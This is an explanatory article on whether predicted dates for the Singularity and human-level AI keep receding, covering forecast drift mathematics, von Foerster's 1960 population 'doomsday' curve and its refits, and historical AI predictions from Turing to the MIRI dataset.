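# Is the Singularity receding? How predicted dates for an intelligence explosion and other breakthroughs have moved

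## What it means for a predicted date to recede

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee what comes after it. In most versions the cause is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. People have predicted dates for both since at least the 1960s. Some of those dates have passed, and a common complaint is that the predicted date moves a year later with every year that goes by.

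The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build that machine, they could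 probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, traces the word "singularity" to Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the idea popular and predicted their own dates for it. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a formula goes to infinity, and Walsh observes that many predictions of a technological Singularity don't contain one. The function 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1, whereas 2^t keeps growing quickly but is finite at every date. The two kinds of growth give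 very different timings. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that intelligence doubling every two years needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model with a mathematical singularity, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

Good's argument has a gap, because even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may come slowly or add up to little. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, so machines can go on improving themselves forever without exceeding double their starting intelligence. Yet Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, which shows that someone can predict a date for superhuman machines and still deny that an explosion will follow.

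### Three claims that people run together

"The Singularity is receding" may mean that predicted dates have passed without the event happening. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had predicted, but he had claimed only that one was more likely than not to be built by then. Well-calibrated predictions made with 55% confidence, for example, are wrong 45% of the time.

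Saying that a predicted date is receding may mean that current predictions keep moving later. The evidence for this has to come from the same person, or from similar people asked the same question, at two or more times, so Good's prediction isn't needed.

A receding date may also mean that progress is slowing, a claim that needs some measure of output per year. Thorstad argues for a version of this claim, reasoning that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Predicted dates can still move nearer during a slowdown if the remaining work turns out to be smaller than forecasters thought. They can also move later while progress speeds up, if forecasters had expected it to speed up even more. In much of the argument about AI forecasts, people offer evidence for one of these claims and conclude another.

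### Measuring the movement

Testing the second claim requires a few terms. The arrival date is when a forecaster expects the event, normally the median, the date by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of having happened. The distance is the arrival date minus the date of the forecast. The drift rate is the number of years the arrival date moves later per calendar year. A date *slips* when its drift rate is between 0 and 1, so it moves later but the distance still shrinks. It *recedes* when the rate is 1 or more, so the distance stays the same or grows.

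The five invented forecasters below all predicted in 2015 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people in most or all mental work) would arrive in 2045.

| Forecaster | Date given in 2015 | Date given in 2025 | Distance in 2015 | Distance in 2025 | Drift rate | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2045 | 2045 | 30 years | 20 years | 0 | fixed |
| Ben | 2045 | 2050 | 30 years | 25 years | 0.5 | slips |
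| Cleo | 2045 | 2055 | 30 years | 30 years | 1 | recedes at a constant distance |
| Dov | 2045 | 2065 | 30 years | 40 years | 2 | recedes, with a growing distance |
| Eve | 2045 | 2035 | 30 years | 10 years | −1 | moves nearer |

Ben's case is easy to misread. His date has moved later, so a critic may say that it will never come, but the distance is still falling by half a year per year. If that went on, the calendar would catch up with his date after another 50 years, in 2075. For Cleo and Dov it would never catch up. (The rate depends on which two forecasts one compares, of course. A date that jumped ten years later and came back again has a drift rate of zero.)

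### Why a later date need not be a mistake

A predicted date can move later even if the forecaster made no mistake, as three small calculations show. In each of them, the forecaster learns only that the event has not happened yet.

The first case is an event with a constant chance of arriving each year, written λ, like the decay of a radioactive atom. The chance that nothing has happened after t years is e^(−λt), which falls to one half when t = ln 2/λ. At λ = 3.5% a year, that is 0.693/0.035, or about 20 years. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains that this kind of process is memoryless, meaning that the time remaining doesn't depend on the time already elapsed. If ten years pass and nothing happens, the median is still about 20 years away, and the same will be true in 2100 if nothing has happened by then. In this case a forecaster who always gives a median of 20 years is correct each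 time, even though the drift rate is exactly 1.

Nobody knows λ, and this makes the date move faster. Suppose the yearly chance is constant but could be anything between zero and some ceiling K, with each value equally likely at the start. Each year without the event makes the higher rates less likely, because a high rate would probably have produced it by now. When Ord averages over the possible rates, the chance of waiting longer than t comes close to 1/(Kt), which halves whenever t doubles. The median remaining wait therefore equals the wait so far. A forecaster who started the clock with Good's paper in 1965 would give a median date of 2005 in 1985, 2045 in 2005 and 2085 in 2025. The date moves two years per year as the forecaster's estimate of λ falls, although nothing about the event has changed and the forecaster has made no error.

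The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the equal-wait rule as a general tool. It says that whatever has lasted some time so far has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves says he thinks Gott applied the rule far too freely. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by the middle of 2008 all six dogs were dead. The rule failed for them because dogs have a known lifespan, and Caves concludes that it is a good guide only where one can't identify any relevant time scale. Ord agrees that Gott's derivation from total ignorance is fragile. He adds that if one is sure the yearly chance of the event is above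 some floor, however low, the drift rate falls from 2 back towards 1 in the long run.

Davidson (2021) tries to apply this reasoning to AI with more care in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He starts from Laplace's rule, under which n failures in a row leave a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. He finds severe problems with using this rule unmodified, so he replaces it with a family of rules and updates each on the fact that nobody had developed AGI by 2020. One input is the year in which the clock starts, and it makes a large difference. Under the plain equal-wait rule, a clock that starts in 1965 gives 2085 when read in 2025, while one that starts with the revival of neural networks in 2012 gives 2038. Both dates move two years later for every year that passes without AGI.

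The third calculation suits a forecaster who does think there is a time scale, based for example on a trend in computing power. Suppose her probabilities for the date form a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years. As Caves recommends for the dogs, she updates on the event's absence by removing the dates that have passed and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. In 2025 this barely changes her forecast, because the curve had only about 2% of its weight before then.

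| Year | Median, if nothing has happened | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2045.3 | 20.3 years |
| 2035 | 2047.0 | 12.0 years |
| 2045 | 2051.7 | 6.7 years |
| 2055 | 2059.1 | 4.1 years |

Her date slips, at first by about two months a year and later by nearly nine, but it never recedes.

A single rule covers all three cases. Call the chance of arrival per year, given that the event has not happened yet, the hazard rate. If S(t) is the chance that nothing has happened by time t, then the median m is the date at which S(m) = S(t)/2, and differentiating both sides gives

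drift rate = (hazard rate now) ÷ (hazard rate at the median date).

Suppose the hazard, the chance per year that the breakthrough happens given that it hasn't yet, is constant. Then the median predicted date moves one year later for every year that passes without the breakthrough. If the hazard falls over time, the date moves later by more than a year for each year that passes. If the hazard rises, as it does for someone who believes that the field is steadily getting closer, the date moves by less than a year. The passing of time alone never makes the median earlier, so a forecaster whose date moves earlier must have learned something else or changed her mind.

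### What would count as bias

The chance of arrival *by a fixed date* behaves differently from the median and is better to watch. In 2025 the bell-curve forecaster gives a 49% chance of arrival by 2045, including a 14% chance of arrival before 2035. By 2035, her 49% will have risen to 100% if the event has happened or fallen to 41% if it hasn't. Weighted by their probabilities, those two outcomes average 0.14 × 100% + 0.86 × 41%, or 49%.

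This holds for any consistent forecaster and any kind of evidence. If she expected her probability to be lower next year, on average, she would already have reason to lower it today. Her median date still drifts later, because people keep asking her for one only while the event hasn't happened. Forecasts about things that still haven't happened therefore tend to shift later, even when every forecaster is reasoning well.

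Drift alone is not enough to show that a forecaster is biased. A better test is to compare her new date with the one her earlier distribution implied. In 2025, her distribution implied that she would say 2047 in 2035 if the event had not happened by then. If she instead says 2055, the extra eight years must come from other news or from a correction. A single revision like this is just learning. But if she keeps adding extra years, an onlooker could have predicted them, and she should have included them from the start. The same applies to a forecaster whose date keeps moving nearer by more than the news warrants.

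A predicted date that stays a constant distance away counts much more heavily against the forecaster when that distance is short. Suppose a forecaster has put the median date 20 years away at every moment for 60 years. Her own forecasts implied a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) that nothing would happen in that time, so bad luck could explain the result. If she had instead put the median one year away for ten years running, the implied chance would have been one in 1,024.

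If forecasts of many different events are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their median predicted dates. The sample has to include events that have already happened. Forecasts of a single event by people who read one another's work don't count as many events, because forecasters who revise their dates together may all be reacting to the same mistake.

### The most likely year, and the moving target

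A predicted date sometimes appears to recede even though the forecaster's view has not changed. The modal date is the single most likely one, and it can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 5% in each year from 2030 to 2040. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without the event, which has an 80% chance of happening, the mode moves to 2028 and the median to the end of 2032. A reader who mistakes the original mode for a median and later sees the new median will think the forecast has slipped by more than five years. The press made this kind of mistake with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.

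With a constant yearly chance the gap is wider still, because the most likely year is always the present one while the median stays 20 years off. The average is not a safe substitute either. *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, a LessWrong post, points out that the plain average date is undefined for anyone who puts some probability on AGI never arriving. The median can become undefined too. Someone who gives 30% to "never", and otherwise expects the constant 3.5% a year, starts with a median 36 years away. After 20 years without AGI, the median is 77 years away. After a little more than 24, the probability of "never" passes one half and the median date no longer exists.

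Differing definitions cause the same sort of problem. Imagine a forecaster who has always thought that AI will be able to do all fully remote jobs by 2030 and all jobs, including physical ones, by 2045. An interviewer asks her about the first in 2020 and the second in 2025, and records both answers as dates for "AGI". Her recorded date has moved 15 years in five, a drift rate of 3, though she hasn't changed her mind. Real records can mix questions in the same way. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's past medians. The entry for November 2023 is his date for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and the one for February 2024 is his date for AGI. Both are 2027, so his forecast looks steady, but the two dates are for different milestones.

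People will also disagree about whether a predicted event has happened. In a discussion of *broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant expected people to disagree for years over whether AI had become able to take over from humanity, much as they have already disagreed for years over whether AGI exists. If each side keeps its own definition, one will record that the event has happened while the other's predicted date continues to move.

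## The population singularity dated 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning nearly two thousand years, and the curve shows the population becoming infinite in late 2026. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense and does not involve machines, but people have since argued that technology was on the same kind of curve. The date has now passed, so anyone can compare the curve with what happened.

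The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but the original paper gives it a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, a range of about 4,000 days.

Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. TIME (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to his view that people must deliberately control their numbers, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, also calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026). In public, though, von Foerster presented the prediction as serious. The historian MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*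 that he had trained as a magician, and that he and his co-authors originally planned to have humanity "choke" to death but settled on "squeezed".

The paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing as it had for the previous two millennia. Von Foerster never gave an infinite population a 50% chance by 2026, so he had no arrival date in the sense defined earlier, and the passage of time hasn't proved him wrong. But the assumed growth did not continue.

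### How a curve reaches infinity in finite time

In ordinary exponential growth, the yearly growth rate a is constant:

dN/dt = aN.

The population N then doubles every ln 2/a years. At 1.4% a year that is about 50 years, however large the population becomes.

Von Foerster and his students let the growth rate rise with the population instead. Animals that compete for food do worse when they are crowded, but people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself from nature. The authors wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), which gives

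dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t),

where t₀ is a constant of integration. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t₀. Since the left-hand side is N raised to a negative power, it can only reach zero if N goes to infinity. Rearranging gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

Their fit gave t₀ = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990, with a margin of 0.009 on k. Because k is close to 1, the predicted population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀. The growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), or about 1% a year with a century left and about 10% with a decade left. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, so a population with 100 years left doubles in about 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

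### When population left the curve

The table shows the fitted curve's value at the start of each year. The recorded figures for 1930 and 1975 come from Perry's *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?* (2026), and the one for 1960 comes from Gibbs. The other recorded figures are rounded standard estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Recorded population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
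| 1930 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years after the paper came out, there were more people than the curve predicted. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, which is about when the predicted figures in the table overtake the actual ones.

According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers had already written to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Von Foerster defended the mathematics, and in 1962 *Science* printed a further reply titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". MacEachern found that von Foerster alone wrote the replies to the letters, although they carried all three authors' names. He also submitted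 a withering rebuttal of one letter, then had to rewrite it at the last minute because the letter was a joke.

The population had to fall behind the curve eventually. There were 3.78 births for every 100 people in 1950, according to Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026). If that birth rate had continued and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.78% a year. The curve's growth rate passes that level late in 2000. To keep up with the curve after that, the population would have needed a higher birth rate than in 1950, even with no deaths.

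Even so, the curve consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall that Nautilus reported in *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Articles that checked the equation include James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?", published in *Science* in 1975, and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987, both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*.

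Population was still ahead of schedule in 1987, but its growth had already stopped accelerating. On the table's figures, population grew by an average of 1.9% a year between 1960 and 1975, against 1.7% on the curve. Between 1975 and 1987 it again grew by 1.9% a year, while the curve's rate rose to 2.2%. Between 1987 and 2000 it grew by 1.5% a year, against 3.0% on the curve. Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The slowdown took three decades to show in the total because population had started ahead of the curve. Testing a prediction of accelerating growth therefore requires checking the growth rate as well as the total, since a total can stay on schedule long after the acceleration has stopped.

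The cause was fewer births. By 2025 the birth rate had fallen to 1.71 per 100 people, less than half its 1950 level. The 1960 paper had recommended cutting births by about half, using a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady. Cohen says that people chose to have fewer children and that von Foerster didn't allow for this possibility. That seems a little unfair to von Foerster, who was urging people to do so, but it is a fair criticism of the equation, which has no term for such a choice. More generally, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), published on the predicted day, that the way someone builds a model determines in advance what results it can give.

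### What happens to the date when someone refits the curve

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N because a hyperbola (the curve above with k = 1) then becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The points from about 1700 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. The singularity year moved by only about three years in the 65 years between the two papers, a drift rate of 0.05.

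Yakovenko's results conflict with another calculation in the 1960 paper, that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko finds that population before 1700 followed a much slower curve with its singularity in 3130, so an Elizabethan fitting that curve would have been wrong by eleven centuries. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Extrapolation could also have overestimated growth. In Birchenall's example, someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, so these years probably aren't accurate to the decade, but they don't seem to fit a single trend toward 2026.

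After 2000 the points rise above Yakovenko's straight line, because population is no longer growing fast enough. He therefore replaces the infinity with a peak:

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²).

Far from t₀, this is almost the same as the hyperbola C/(t₀ − t), but at t₀ it equals C/τ instead of infinity. With τ = 32 years, the model's population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. Yakovenko's data show 8.06 billion people in 2023, and DeGeurin gives about 8.3 billion in 2026, which is already above the predicted maximum four years before the predicted peak. The United Nations expects around 10 billion by 2100.

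Yakovenko cites reports of falling fertility in support of an early peak. Fertility has probably dropped below the replacement level as of 2026, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). But a population can keep growing for decades after that, because the large generations already alive will have more children.

The choice of 2030 is also less certain than it looks. Yakovenko describes an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used population data up to 2000 and tried three singularity years. For 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three are near 1, so changing the exponent can mostly compensate for moving the date 20 years later. Yakovenko rejects 2040 and 2050 because his formula can't fit the data after 2000 with either date, whatever the value of τ. This argument depends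 on the same formula that produced the 8.23 billion peak.

A web page on the model, *End of the world in 2026?*, lets readers vary the date and the exponent, and suggests that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. On that curve, population grows by a factor of 1.9 between 1960 and 2020, while the real factor was 2.6, though the fit may look reasonable on a chart covering two thousand years.

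So a fit to three centuries of data hardly moves the date, because the old data hold it in place. A fit to only the latest data behaves very differently. Take a hyperbola through two points, with population N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂. It becomes infinite at

t₀ = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × N₁/(N₂ − N₁).

Applying this to each pair of neighbouring rows in the population table gives the following dates.

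| Data used | Singularity year | Years left at the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 and 1960 | 2020 | 60 |
| 1960 and 1975 | 2020 | 45 |
| 1975 and 1987 | 2035 | 48 |
| 1987 and 2000 | 2059 | 59 |
| 2000 and 2020 | 2092 | 72 |

The predicted date stayed the same until 1975, as it would if population growth were hyperbolic. Between 1975 and 2020 it slipped by 72 years, a drift rate of 1.6 years per year, and by 2020 the predicted singularity was further away than it had been in 1960.

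This happens because, on a hyperbola with k = 1, the number of years left equals one divided by the growth rate, so growth of 2% a year always implies that 50 years are left. Someone who keeps fitting hyperbolas to a population growing at a steady 2% will keep getting a date 50 years away, which means the date recedes by exactly one year per year. If growth slows, the date recedes faster. This forecaster is using the wrong kind of curve, unlike the waiting forecasters described earlier, who were reasoning correctly. A fitted singularity that keeps receding is good evidence that the growth is not hyperbolic.

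### The "cancelled" singularity

In a 2019 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain why growth followed a hyperbola and then stopped doing so. He marked his explanation as very speculative and credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Their account starts in a world where most people live at subsistence level. Better technology there produces more food, and more food produces more people rather than richer ones. Population N is then proportional to the level of technology A. People also invent things, so suppose that each person adds the same small percentage to technology each year, whatever its level. This means that dA/dt = cNA for some constant c. Since N is proportional to A, population obeys the same rule:

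dN/dt = cN².

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1, though he wrote about coalitions rather than inventions. Yakovenko derives a similar equation by assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to both itself and the number of people.

Alexander then looks at the world economy. Its doubling time shrank for most of history, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, and he connects this trend with Kurzweil's prediction of a Singularity in the same period. The doubling time stopped shrinking around 1960, and by his account the economy has since grown at a steady 2% or so. By the rule above, a singularity date refitted to that growth would always be 50 years away. He thinks the loop broke because people began to have fewer children than they could afford, so extra wealth no longer produced extra people, some of whom would have been inventors. Machines replaced some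 of the missing labour, but they couldn't invent things as people could.

AI systems that could do research might make growth hyperbolic again, because money would buy more of them and their discoveries would produce more money. Alexander argues that the systems needn't be much smarter than people for this to work, so long as the computing power available for research keeps rising with wealth. It would fail if new ideas became harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grew, which is Thorstad's objection to an intelligence explosion.

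The timing doesn't fit this theory well. People doing research in the 1960s and 1970s had mostly been born before 1950, when population was still keeping up with the curve. If a shortage of births had held back invention, the economy should have stopped accelerating a generation after births fell, but it stopped at about the same time. Alexander's partial answer is that most inventions come from a few rich countries where population growth slowed earlier.

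There is also some doubt that history followed one curve. Christiano does not see the Industrial Revolution as a break in the growth of total output. In his view, technology had begun to improve faster than people could multiply, so the gains went into higher incomes instead of larger populations. Yakovenko does find a break in population growth, around 1693, and Naudé (2026), using a different kind of model in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700. If growth has come in separate phases, each with its own cause, there is less reason to expect AI to return it to an earlier trend.

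The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott provide a more direct challenge. In work summarised by the Stone Center, they find that falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth. Part of their evidence comes from US commuting zones, which are local labour markets. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) charts how output per worker in these zones changed after births fell. This counts against the idea that fewer babies mean a weaker economy, but it is less useful as evidence about the supply of inventions, because a zone with few children can use ideas from anywhere. Alexander's loop depends on the number of inventors in the whole world, so a comparison between US commuting zones can't test it.

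Even if Alexander and Christiano are right, the population curve can't be used to predict when an AI singularity would happen. The years 2026 and 2030 come from extending a trend in births and deaths. A feedback loop driven by AI would begin when AI systems could take over the work of human researchers, and population figures contain no information about when that will be.

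## Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

When von Foerster fitted his curve to population, people were already predicting dates for machine intelligence. The first famous prediction came from the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. The computer would need a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. He added that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

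Turing's prediction about the imitation game came true 14 or 25 years late, depending on which test one accepts. In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. The organisers announced that it had passed, but many AI researchers objected. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, a result that is much harder to dispute. Such models need far more storage than Turing allowed. His prediction that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted has not yet come true.

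In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions, all for the following ten years:

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late.
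- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996, but a person had proposed it. People can disagree about which later result was the first to meet every condition.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon said in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's music aesthetically interesting, so the prediction was either nearly true when he made it or too vague to grade.
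- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. This hasn't happened.

Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, so it failed in 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This context softens the prediction less than it seems to, because people can keep a comparative advantage in a job that machines are also able to do, if the machines are more useful elsewhere.

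Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He gave no year, but a generation of 25 or 30 years would have ended in the 1990s. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotes were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later said that his real estimate had been between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of this view is from 1981.

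These predictions were not typical of the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% expected them to take longer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that the methods of the day wouldn't lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct. But it would have been hard to know whom to believe at the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, should by all reasonable measures have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

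In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI, and the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time. For years afterwards few experts published dates for human-level AI, and Muehlhauser knows of only three individual predictions between 1971 and 1992.

### How 257 predictions became 95 dates

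Famous predictions are a poor sample, since people remember them for being wrong. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave some indication of when to expect human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's.

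Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a 50% date, he used it. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2020 to 2045" became 2032. For a group of experts, he used the median expert. Some people had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, and he didn't adjust their dates because there were roughly as many of one kind as of the other. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which might mean a range or an end date. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that his method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

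Predictions most often put human-level AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts showed no particular skill. They had expected this, because people judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive.

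The 16-to-25-year range was the most common answer, but it held only roughly a third of the predictions, so "always twenty years away" does not describe most of them. Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' preference for that range weak evidence.

### Why a constant distance matters

Even so, this is the strongest evidence for the joke, because the collection covers six decades. If everyone since 1950 had predicted the same date, 2030, it would have been 70 years away for predictions made in 1960, 40 for those made in 1990, and 20 for those made in 2010. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its distance would be −1. If people instead picked distances without regard to the year, the correlation would be about zero and the pooled date would recede by one year each year. AI Impacts finds a correlation of 0.13, much closer to the second case.

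But most of the predictions date from the last twenty years of the collection, so the correlation is weak evidence about the longer run. The cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead has the same weakness. If many people in 2005 and 2010 expected AI in about 2028, they would all fall in that range even if their date never moved again. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How We're Predicting AI* similarly suggested that experts might be converging on a calendar date and non-experts copying them. Someone familiar with the data replied that the predictors rarely cited one another. The commenter answered that they could still have read the same things, and proposed testing the idea by waiting to see whether experts still said 2040 in the 2020s and 2030s.

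According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, if predictions keep placing human-level AI the same number of years away, that is some evidence that people were ignoring what had changed around them. But it also notes that some reasonable forecasts stay the same as time passes, such as those that assume an equal chance of arrival each year.

The pooled date of a set of predictions can also recede when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose one researcher predicts in 1970 that AI will arrive in 1990, another predicts in 1990 that it will arrive in 2010, and neither ever revises the date. The pooled date has moved 20 years later in 20 years, but each person's drift rate is zero. AI Impacts' version of the data is of little use for measuring any one person's drift, because it leaves out repeat predictions made less than ten years apart.

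One early forecaster, I. J. Good, left a series of predictions, which Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives 1979 with a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would lead an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his predicted date moved 16 years later, a drift rate of 2, and the distance to it grew from 16 years to 24. The milestones differ slightly, but Good expected each of them to lead quickly to the same explosion, so his predicted Singularity did recede.

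### The Maes-Garreau law

Another theory is that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to a survey in which Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that human minds would be uploaded into computers. She compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched for each person, but nobody kept the data.

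If the law were true, each person's predicted date would stay fixed, because the year they turn seventy doesn't change. The pooled date would still recede as younger forecasters replaced older ones. The law could therefore explain why AI always seems a couple of decades away, even if no one revises a forecast.

The evidence is against the idea that forecasters tend to predict breakthroughs for around the time they can expect to die, at least for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not much more than the roughly 17% expected by chance if the predicted dates were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after it.

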